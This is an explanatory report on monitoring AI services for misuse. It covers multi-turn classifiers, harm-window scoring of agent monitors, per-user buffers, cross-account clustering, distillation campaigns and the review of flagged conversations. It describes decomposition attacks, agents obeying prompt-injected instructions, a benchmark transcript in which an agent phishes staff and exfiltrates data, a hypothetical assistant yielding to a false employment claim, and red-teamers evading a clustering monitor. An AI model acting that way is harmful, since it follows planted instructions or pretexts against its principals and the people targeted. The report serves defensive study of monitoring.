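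TurnGate was also weaker on subjects it had not trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version. Results were more encouraging on prompts from three other benchmarks, where TurnGate reduced the attacker's success in 10 of 12 categories. The exceptions were economic harm and, more surprisingly, malware and hacking in one of the benchmarks.

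### A window instead of a single turn

Unlike a chat model, which does harm by supplying information, an agent can do harm with every action it takes. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts therefore uses a harm window. The window opens at the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes at the tool call that carries out the user's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

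In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts an email at message 14 meant to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. A first flag here is too early, because a draft that nobody has received hasn't hurt anyone. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the replies, uses a stolen password to enter the company's staff portal, and sends the company's financial data to the attacker at message 68, when the window closes. Any first flag from message 25 to 68 counts, but one at message 71 is too late because the data has already gone.

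The benchmark contains 582 harmful decomposed tasks and 583 harmless tasks of the same form. A harder set mixes harmless requests into the 582 harmful tasks. Another 2,828 transcripts contain prompt injections, which the agent follows in 1,881 cases and ignores in the rest. The remaining 1,644 transcripts are copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses partway through. Google's open model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tool results, so no real system or person was involved.

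Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were language models with written instructions and three were guard models. The table shows results for four of them on the decomposed tasks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall and the first timing column each use the threshold that gave the best result on that measure while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts. For the last column, they chose the threshold in advance on a small separate set of harmless transcripts and averaged the results over 500 random choices of that set.

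| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 26% |
| Suspicious quotes that a first model selects from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 36% |

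The monitor with the highest AUC and recall had the worst timing of the four. AUC depends only on the highest suspicion score anywhere in a transcript, so giving that score to the first message doesn't lower a monitor's AUC. The last column is the most relevant to a real service, which has to set its threshold before traffic arrives. With thresholds set in advance, the simplest monitor had better timing than the one that judged the same actions with the whole conversation as context.

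Timing was much easier with prompt injection. The monitor that judged the latest action in context raised its first flag inside the window in 95% of those attacks. Their median window is only two messages, compared with ten for decomposed tasks, but the harm begins abruptly when the agent switches from ordinary work to following the planted instruction. Decomposed tasks become suspicious gradually.

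### Early flags with good reasons

Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposed tasks came too early. In one test with a preset threshold, the monitor that judged actions in context flagged 74% of harmful transcripts too early and fewer than 1% too late.

Some of these flags were early only by the benchmark's definition. The window always opens on one of the agent's messages, but the monitor that judged the whole conversation's intent often flagged the user's request just before it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, the share of first flags in the window rose from 17% to 41%. They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. The remaining one was unjustified.

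A provider that prohibits writing phishing emails would want a flag at message 14 of the example, so the benchmark's window starts too late for it. The start of the window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 marked it for the decomposed tasks, and a model from OpenAI that labelled 40 of the same transcripts marked the same message in only 27. Low timing scores therefore don't show that monitors raise flags at random, though they do show that a service can't assume a flag means harm has begun.

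A more serious problem is that monitors often flag transcripts in which the agent refuses. In 548 of these transcripts, the agent completes the early steps and then declines the first one that would do harm. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these 548 with most models, several times the 10% that the researchers allowed for harmless transcripts. The monitor that judged overall intent usually gave the refusal a suspicion score above 8 out of 10. An agent that declines because the requests resemble fraud has to mention fraud, and the monitor apparently treated this as further evidence against the conversation. A service using that monitor would send its reviewers many cases in which the agent had already refused the harmful step.

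### Guard models can do well or badly

Guard models' results vary so much between tests that a single score gives a deployer little guidance. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives an average F1 score of 90 out of 100 for the eight-billion-parameter version on English prompt benchmarks. The model has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe, and its developers chose the better mode for each benchmark. Shen and colleagues also blocked controversial content, as in strict mode, and the same version missed nearly four fifths of their attacks.

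Spreading an attack over several turns doesn't always defeat a guard model. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard reached an AUC of 0.997 on a set of human-written conversations, while the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.695.

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard switched places on Pramod and colleagues' decomposed tasks. Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of 0.91 and a recall of 83%, and its first flag fell inside the harm window in 42% of cases, compared with 0.90, 69% and 27% for Qwen3Guard. Replacing Llama Guard's standard list of forbidden content with one written for the benchmark raised its recall to almost 90%. The new list didn't help with prompt injection, where the AUC stayed at 0.80, because neither list had a category for an agent obeying an instruction that its user never gave.

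Much of this variation probably comes from how openly the harm appears in the text. An agent that logs in with a stolen password leaves a record that a content classifier can recognise, while each answer in the chemistry dialogues may look like something from a textbook. The tests also differed in model versions and thresholds, so no one has measured the effect of openness alone. A deployer choosing a guard model would learn more by testing candidates on a few hundred of its own conversations than from any of these averages.

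### The right moment depends on the service

The closure turn and the harm window can imply conflicting times to step in during the same conversation. In the phishing transcript, the overall goal is to steal financial data, and the agent doesn't commit to the final theft until message 67. A monitor that waited until the full goal was achievable would first let the agent deceive the staff and use their passwords. The harm window allows a monitor to act 42 messages earlier, because the intermediate steps also harm people.

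In a chat about chemistry, the answers before the closure turn are by definition not enough to carry out the harm, and students need many of them. If a harm window opened at the first worrying answer, the monitor would be allowed to block early, which Shen and colleagues try to discourage. The closure turn therefore suits services that mainly provide information, and the harm window suits agents that can send messages, move money or change files.

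Harm-window scoring gives the same credit for a flag at message 25, before any employee has received the email, as for one at message 67, when only the financial data is left to protect. Closure-turn scoring assumes that one particular answer gives the user the capability, though in a long technical conversation the user may gain it gradually. The two sets of results also aren't comparable, because hitting a single turn is harder than hitting a window with a median length of ten messages.

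### Would a product tolerate one wrong block in six?

TurnGate blocked 16.6% of the harmless dialogues in its test, or about one in six. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the rate for ordinary conversations should be much lower. But such difficult cases are normal for a chemistry tutor or an assistant for security staff, and few customers would keep paying for a tool that cut off one in six of their sessions.

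Misuse is also rare, so most of the conversations a monitor blocks are harmless. Suppose such a tool has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in the test, TurnGate would stop 82 of the harmful ones at or before closure. It would also stop about 1,640 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 20 for each of those 82.

A general assistant can tolerate more errors. If 2% of its harmless conversations resembled those in the test, and TurnGate blocked none of the others, it would block about 0.33% of all harmless conversations. That is more than six times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its classifiers, though Anthropic's rate is per query and this one is per conversation.

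Single-subject versions of TurnGate did considerably better. The chemistry version blocked 2.6% of harmless chemistry dialogues, and the cybersecurity version blocked 7.1% of harmless cybersecurity dialogues. These rates average about 5%, less than a third of the combined version's rate, and the share of attacks missed was almost the same. It is unclear why the combined version did so much worse, and the chemistry and cybersecurity figures are each based on only about 30 harmless prompts. Even so, a provider could sort conversations by topic first, as OpenAI does in its cascade for biology, and send each to a specialised monitor.

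A provider could also reduce the harm from each mistake. Shen and colleagues suggest that a later version of TurnGate might remove the dangerous part of an answer, offer a safe alternative or ask the user a clarifying question. Answering a clarifying question would take a student a minute, whereas they would lose their work if the session ended. With its present error rate, TurnGate is better suited to triggering a second check of that kind than to ending conversations by itself.

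## How can requests spread over many conversations or accounts be connected?

TurnGate's simulated attacker could start again after every block, and a real user can do the same. Suppose the safe maker's user asks about flat batteries on Monday, the technician's visit on Tuesday and the single component on Thursday, each time in a new conversation, and then combines the answers. Each conversation contains one ordinary question, so a monitor that checks one conversation at a time has almost no evidence of what the user is doing. The deployer would first have to know that the three conversations belong to one person, and then pick out the three relevant questions from everything else that person has asked.

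### One user with a long history

The simplest case is a user who keeps the same account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well a service could detect decomposition by such a user. They used harmless and harmful requests on the same subjects, mainly biology. The harmless ones came from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet almost never refuse these questions. For the harmful ones, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous versions, then kept 50 biology questions that Claude refused and weaker models usually got wrong.

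A small model then split the questions in both groups into smaller questions. The detector had to classify the original question as harmless or harmful from just one of these smaller questions. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on this task, not far above chance, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks.

Training Llama Guard on a fifth of the data raised its AUC to 0.76 for the pieces and 0.89 for the jailbreaks. The test favored the classifier because the same small model had written both the training and the test examples. Even so, Llama Guard rated a harmless piece as more harmful than a harmful one about a quarter of the time. Further training may not help much, since a piece of a forbidden question can be identical to a question a biology student would ask.

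### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

A service that can trace requests to one user could have a classifier judge that user's most recent requests together instead of a single message, but a classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once. Brown and colleagues assume a limit of about 30 requests of 1,000 tokens each. If a user spreads ten suspicious requests evenly over a history of 400, only one in every 40 is suspicious. The last 30 then include at most one, so the classifier can't detect a pattern.

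The researchers instead use a buffer that holds the 30 requests with the highest harm scores from the user's whole history. The trained Llama Guard scores each new request, which enters the buffer if it outscores one already there. A language model then reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the service refuses the user's later requests. In the example, the buffer has room for all ten suspicious requests, however far apart they were.

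The buffer has room for the ten suspicious requests and 20 others, so all ten get in only if at most 20 of the 390 harmless requests outscore the lowest-scoring of them. With an AUC of 0.76, about 94 harmless requests would outscore a typical suspicious one. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the buffer would hold about three of the ten at that AUC and about six at an AUC of 0.89. Three is four times as many as the last 30 requests would contain on average, and it may be enough to show a pattern. The scorer should also do better for a user whose other requests are about recipes and emails, which are easier to recognise as harmless than the biology questions in this test.

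The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. Compared with judging each request alone, using the buffer raised the AUC of the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at connecting them, so it makes sense to have a small trained guard choose the requests and a larger model read them together.

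The next table gives precision with thresholds set to catch 90% of the harm. The paper's "FPR" column gives the share of flags that are wrong, not the usual false positive rate.

| Harmful share of requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

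Judging requests one by one becomes useless as harmful requests get rarer. When 1 in 100 is harmful, more than 98% of the flags are wrong. The buffer's precision is steadier, although more than 80% of its flags are also wrong. That steadiness is odd, because if 1 in 4,000 of a user's requests is harmful, a user with 400 requests has most likely sent no harmful ones. Unless the histories in this test were much longer, the buffer could catch 90% of such users only by flagging nearly everyone. Its 17% precision would then mostly reflect the proportion of simulated users who were harmful. That proportion would be far smaller on a real service, so precision would be lower too.

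A buffer is also least fair to honest people who use a service heavily for sensitive work. It keeps a user's 30 most suspicious requests even if the user has done nothing wrong, and a longer history gives it more requests to choose from. If 2% of a security tester's requests get high scores, the buffer will contain only high-scoring requests after about 1,500 requests. The model that reads the buffer could judge such a user more fairly if it were also given the total number of requests.

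### Grouping similar conversations from different accounts

A record kept for each account can miss a user who has several accounts. The provider can instead look for conversations that resemble each other, whoever sent them. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, was an early system of this kind. It groups conversation snippets so that staff can look for coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues note that it processed millions of snippets but that its developers published no figures on how well it performed.

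Periodically regrouping all the conversations works for investigating an attack afterwards, but it is too slow to stop one in progress. Checking every pair among 100,000 conversations takes about five billion comparisons. Checking only the newest conversation against the rest takes about 100,000, but the service would have to repeat that for every request.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* by comparing each request with a summary of each cluster. An ordinary monitor first gives the request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then turns the same text into an embedding and compares it with the centre of each cluster, so 500 clusters require 500 comparisons. The request joins the nearest cluster and shifts its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.

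Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. A second language model reads them along with the new request if the new request has a fairly high score itself or if the cluster has gathered enough moderate scores from different sessions. Suppose a cluster needs at least three requests above 0.3, with a total of at least 1.4. Requests scoring 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 from three different accounts would total 1.5 and trigger the check, although none would be alarming alone. These thresholds are invented, and the researchers tuned the real ones on separate data.

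The researchers tested the system on hacking exercises that a program had split among many agent sessions. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. They hid 50 such attacks among harmless conversations and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

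| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, clustering increased the share of attacks caught by about 11 percentage points at the same false positive rate. It also halved the number of wrongful refusals needed to catch 85% of the attacks. Even so, in a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the monitor would refuse about 1,170 harmless ones to reach that 85%. The advantage also narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, and a large provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

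Clustering also caught attacks sooner, though some still got far. At the 85% setting, 1% of attacks completed about 25 or more harmful steps before detection, compared with about 37 or more for an ordinary monitor that caught 68%. These figures count missed attacks at their full length. Clustering rarely needed the second model, so about 99% of requests took roughly as long as with the ordinary monitor.

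The harmless traffic came from collections of coding and web-browsing tasks, while the attacks were all security exercises. A cluster of security requests was therefore more likely to be an attack in this test than on a service with many honest security testers. The researchers' policy prohibited exploit exercises and allowed defensive work, but separating the two would probably be harder in a real company's traffic.

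Six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. They could inspect its scores and clusters. They found that varying the vocabulary could spread one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous requests also stayed in clusters too long and caused false alarms.

The exercise also showed that the monitor was good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try many variants, which resemble each other even when they come from different user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, while within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. This suggests that clustering helps with repeated attempts in general, including those by people who never split a task.

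### Sixteen million exchanges from 24,000 accounts

The largest campaigns of this kind that Anthropic had disclosed by February 2026 were distillation attempts, which aimed to train other models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of running them. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account.

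A single request in such a campaign can be harmless. One example resembles a normal instruction to a data analyst, asking for insights based on real data and transparent reasoning. A classifier that examines one exchange at a time could not flag this request without also flagging many ordinary data analysis requests. According to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

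To connect the accounts, the company relied heavily on information other than the text, including IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Different signals were useful against different campaigns. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but their metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so such a switch is stronger evidence of coordination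 when the accounts already have something else in common.

Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When the provider bans one account, another replaces it. An account in such a network doesn't correspond to a single person, so a buffer of its most suspicious requests might combine messages from several strangers.

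Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions but describes the evidence only in general terms, so outsiders can't check how strong each link was. It also uses the cases to argue for export controls on computer chips, a policy it already supported. The list of signals still shows what a provider can use when the requests themselves are innocuous.

### When only the text is left

An organised group can try to remove the signals that connect its accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) investigates what a provider could still learn from the text of the requests. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, who was unusually open about the results. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and reports that 74 of them failed.

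The main difficulty is that honest users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor that looks for unusually similar accounts will always find some. It can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week.

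If honest groups sometimes behave exactly like the campaign, there is a strict limit on how often any monitor can catch it:

detection rate ≤ α/π

Here α is the share of campaign-free weeks in which the provider accepts a false alarm, and π is the share of weeks in which such a matching honest group appears. If α is 1% and π is 20%, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. A better language model wouldn't raise this limit, because the two groups' requests follow the same pattern.

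Khilar tested several detectors on the WildChat logs, treating each anonymised IP address as an account. The main detectors summarise the subjects each account asks about and compare them with the previous four weeks of traffic. They then search for groups of accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction, and compare the most coherent group with those found in past weeks.

The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or about 33 each. That matched an ordinary account's activity, so monitors that judged accounts separately caught almost nothing. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, the three main group detectors caught plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. They raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks, twice the intended rate.

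However, the 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each successful test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%, so detection was much easier in the successful tests than it would be for a large provider. The tests also had few independent observations, so even a detector with no false alarms in 24 weeks could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12% of weeks.

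The detectors also react to honest organisations that test models. When a simulated group ran a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, one of the detectors raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. The requests provided the same kind of evidence in both cases and differed only in purpose. An alarm is therefore a reason for a person to investigate, but a poor reason to ban anyone automatically.

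The text of requests is much more useful once the provider has connected some of the accounts by other means. In one test, Khilar gave the system 30% of a campaign's accounts, and it used the similarity of their requests to find between 96% and 100% of the whole campaign. The test conditions were favourable, because the system was given the campaign's size and used thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test data. The result still suggests that investigators could start with accounts that share a payment method or network address, then look for others with similar requests.

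Khilar summarises two campaigns from Anthropic's September 2026 report that differ widely in how hard their requests are to connect. One ran for three months and totalled over 151 million exchanges across at least 3,500 accounts, an average of several hundred per account per day. Anthropic connected the accounts through the one fixed prompt they all used. The other campaign forwarded almost 300,000 requests from a service's real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or only about six per account per day. Khilar didn't simulate this kind of traffic but suspects that no monitor using text alone could recognise it.

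### What linkage needs, and what it costs users

Connecting requests first requires a stable identifier. If a deployer sends the safety identifiers described earlier, the provider can connect one end user's conversations within that deployer's product. If two deployers make up their own codes, the same person will have a different code in each product. A deployer also can't supply a stable code for someone it doesn't recognise. On the safe maker's website, where visitors may chat without signing in, someone who chats on Monday and returns on Thursday may look like two people.

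The second requirement is a record that covers the whole period of the pattern. Somebody who sends five requests a day needs 80 days to send the 400 in the earlier example, so OpenAI's API logs, which last up to 30 days by default, would contain at most 150 of them. Clustering may need a shorter record if all the pieces of an attack arrive within hours.

Some methods let a provider keep numbers for longer than text. Khilar's system needs four weeks of requests for comparison, which just fits into 30 days. It also needs scores from at least eight past weeks to set its threshold, but these contain no messages, so a provider could keep them after deleting the text. Once the text is gone, though, nobody can recalculate old scores with an improved detector or check what caused a high one.

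When a customer has zero data retention, the provider keeps no text to search later. A log in storage the customer controls, as in the schemes OpenAI and Anthropic have announced, could support a buffer for each of that customer's users. Finding a campaign spread over several customers would be harder, because it would require combining some information from each log, such as embeddings or scores.

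Identity checks are the third requirement, since stable codes and long records are of little use if people can easily open new accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their buffer fails against people who rotate accounts. They argue that rotation still takes effort, because each new account may need a new payment method or proof of identity, and that frequent switching may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could verify their customers' identities, as banks must. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

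All three measures affect far more honest users than dishonest ones. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers by examining request metadata. Comparable metadata might also identify an ordinary customer who never gave a name. People who ask about an illness, an abusive partner or a problem at work may have good reasons to prefer a service that can't connect their questions.

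A buffer keeps only the most alarming requests from a user's history. For an honest user, the 30 highest-scoring requests might include a question about overdoses, a violent scene from a novel and a worry about a relative's behaviour. These are probably among the messages the person would least want a stranger to read, so keeping only 30 of 400 messages reduces the intrusion on privacy by much less than it reduces the number of messages stored.

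Clustering creates a different risk, because one person's messages can affect how the service treats another's. Khilar warns that pooling everyone's requests into one statistic can open side channels, which let someone infer private information from a system's behaviour. For example, if a monitor refused a request only because others had recently sent similar ones, the refusal would reveal something about those users.

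Summaries of clusters can also be sensitive. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, reproduces a prompt for having a model describe each group of statements in two sentences. It includes an instruction to name harmful or sensitive topics specifically, because "specificity is necessary for monitoring". But a description specific enough to help a safety team could also reveal private information about someone, particularly if the group is small.

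The measured gains to weigh against these drawbacks are moderate. In simulated traffic, clustering caught 66% of attacks instead of 55% at the same false positive rate, and the buffer's best result was a rise in AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Such gains may justify longer records for requests about weapons or break-ins, where one missed campaign could do great damage, but they are a weak case for keeping everyone's conversations on all subjects. A provider could limit the drawbacks by keeping text only for high-risk subjects, storing scores instead of messages where possible, and letting staff see who sent a message only after an alarm has passed a second check.

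### Evidence from outside the request log

Longer records and better clustering can't solve the whole problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that request records alone can't show whether accounts that a service can't link are pooling their answers. A monitor that knew where every answer went could wait for the request that would complete a harmful task and refuse only that one. The remedies listed in the paper therefore supply some of this missing information or limit what people can do with the answers.

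Some remedies make identities more reliable or harder to replace. They include payment requirements, rate limits, and reputation systems that give a new account fewer privileges than one with a long, clean history. Privacy-preserving credentials could also let people prove that they meet a condition, such as having passed an identity check, without telling the service who they are. Sun and colleagues caution that strong identity and authorisation requirements still reduce access and privacy, and that people can find ways around them. A new customer with an urgent and legitimate need would start with the same low reputation as an attacker's newest account.

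Other remedies restrict how answers can be used. A provider can authorise an account for a particular job, limit the tools an agent may use, or run its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to outside systems. These measures suit agents better than chat, because a service can control where an agent's program runs but not what a person does with an explanation. The safe maker's equivalent is to leave the technician's procedure out of the assistant's reference material, so that there is less to collect through several accounts.

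A provider can also create new evidence by experiment. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether the group's work moves to other accounts then. Because the periods are random, ordinary changes in traffic are unlikely to match them. In simulations, the method caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also falsely flagged an honest team in 82% to 98% of tests where the team's software switched accounts when one became slow. The version with twelve weekly periods takes about three months, and legitimate customers in the suspected group get slower service in the meantime.

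## What happens to an interaction once it is flagged?

A flag marks a possible problem, which the service still has to check. Some consequences follow within seconds, before any person has read the conversation. Others, such as a ban or a report to the police, depend on what a reviewer finds. OpenAI has described this process in some detail, mainly for threats of violence, while Anthropic's published cases include more about what investigators find.

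### From an automatic block to a reviewer

The first response is usually automatic. A classifier can stop the answer or pass the exchange to a stronger classifier. With Fable 5.2, an older model can answer instead. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence. If that happens repeatedly, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

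Human reviewers then examine at least some flagged interactions. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated six days later, says only that staff "may review" flagged content. The second account is more plausible for a service of ChatGPT's size, because there would be too many flags for staff to review them all.

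Reviewers at OpenAI look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or give it a low priority, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case for a closer look. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go on to an in-depth investigation, where staff use structured criteria to assess the risk.

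An account's history can change how a reviewer understands a flag. A request to get past a login page looks less suspicious if the user has spent months testing the same company's servers with its apparent consent. But a clean history may be weak evidence that an account is harmless. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened one of those eight would have had no reason to investigate further.

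The account's history may also belong to someone other than the attacker. In another of Anthropic's cases, extortionists stole companies' API keys, the codes that give programs access to a paid AI account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A reviewer in such a case has to notice that the behaviour changed, cancel the key and warn its owner rather than ban them, since the owner is a victim too.

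### How many flags would be false

Misuse is so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false flags. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million daily conversations are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 90 of them and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

A second classifier then rechecks the flags. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 86 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones. If the reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly, they confirm about 81 of the harmful conversations and mistakenly label five harmless ones as harmful.

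| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second classifier | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| After human review | 81 | 5 | 94% |

The second classifier makes human review practical. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the first monitor's flags would take about 1,680 hours a day, or 210 people working eight-hour shifts. Four people could review the 186 flags that remain after the second classifier.

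The 1% figure may be too optimistic, however, because the 10,000 false flags are the harmless conversations that the first monitor rated most like misuse. A second classifier trained on similar data might flag the same ones. If it flagged 5% of them, reviewers would receive 500 harmless conversations along with the 86 harmful ones, and only about 15% of the flags would be correct. Two classifiers that make different mistakes, such as Anthropic's probe and its text classifier, are therefore more useful than two similar ones.

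The same arithmetic applies to image detection. OpenAI developed a classifier for images of child sexual abuse with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such material. In early tests, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). If reviewers had previously received 100 flags, 20 of them correct, they would now receive 52, with the same 20 correct. Precision would rise from 20% to 38%, which fits the report that flagged images are now twice as likely to be abusive.

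### Establishing what the model did

A reviewer has to judge what the user attempted separately from what the model produced, because how alarming the requests look is not a reliable guide to whether the answers were harmful. Only the answers show whether the safeguards worked, but the attempt can justify action against an account even if every request failed. In the chikungunya case, for example, Anthropic investigated even though its classifier had blocked all the exchanges.

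Safeguards sometimes stop some of an account's harmful requests and miss others. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked to Iranian security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests for propaganda and profiles of individuals, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. One result was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users. A reviewer who counted only refusals would have greatly overestimated how well the safeguards worked.

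An answer can also break the rules without being useful. For example, the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 received some passwords that didn't work. Judging usefulness may take an expert, particularly in science. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes how scientists and defence experts checked whether ChatGPT's answers on these subjects were accurate and helpful. A reviewer should at least record whether the model refused, gave a forbidden answer that was useless, or gave a forbidden answer that was useful.

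Whether an answer is forbidden depends on the tool that gives it. Instructions for measuring a dangerous drug may be appropriate from an assistant for hospital pharmacists but not from a homework tutor. A provider checks the answer against its usage policy, while a deployer checks it against both that policy and its own instructions to the model. A cake recipe from the safe maker's assistant would be outside the assistant's job, but it would be unsafe only if it concealed a way to open a safe.

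The reviewer then reads the answers in order and finds the first one outside the limit, which may come well before the one the monitor flagged. In the safe maker's conversation, the first two answers are acceptable. Suppose that in the third turn, after the user claims to have joined the service team, the assistant lists the stages of the technician's work in order. The list isn't enough to open a safe, so the closure turn is still the fifth, when the assistant writes the recipe. But in the third turn the assistant has already begun to explain what its instructions forbid, in response to the claim of employment. A reviewer who started from the recipe might conclude that the disguise was the main problem and overlook the false claim.

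After finding that answer, the reviewer still has to explain it. The table gives four common explanations, each of which needs a different response.

| Cause | What the reviewer finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear policy | Reasonable people could disagree about whether the rules allowed the answer | Rewrite the rule |
| Missed detection | The rule was clear, but the monitor did not flag the answer, or flagged it too late | Correct the monitor, or give it more of the conversation |
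| Model compliance | The rule was clear, but the model gave in to a pretext, a rewording or a disguise | Change the model's training or instructions, or remove the material it drew on |
| Legitimate use | The user was entitled to the answer | Clear the user and correct the flag |

Several causes can apply to one conversation. If the safe maker instructs the assistant to support new service staff but doesn't say how to recognise them, the policy is unclear. The monitor also missed the third answer, and the assistant complied with the request for a recipe although nothing in its instructions allowed it. If the user turned out to be a real trainee, the content of the answer would have been legitimate, but the public website would still be the wrong place to give it.

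A reviewer can test an explanation by rerunning the conversation with one thing changed. If the assistant lists the technician's stages in 18 of 20 runs when the user claims to work for the company, but in 3 of 20 without that claim, the claim was probably the main cause. If the assistant lists them in 18 runs either way, checking employees' identities more carefully would achieve little. A single rerun isn't enough because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

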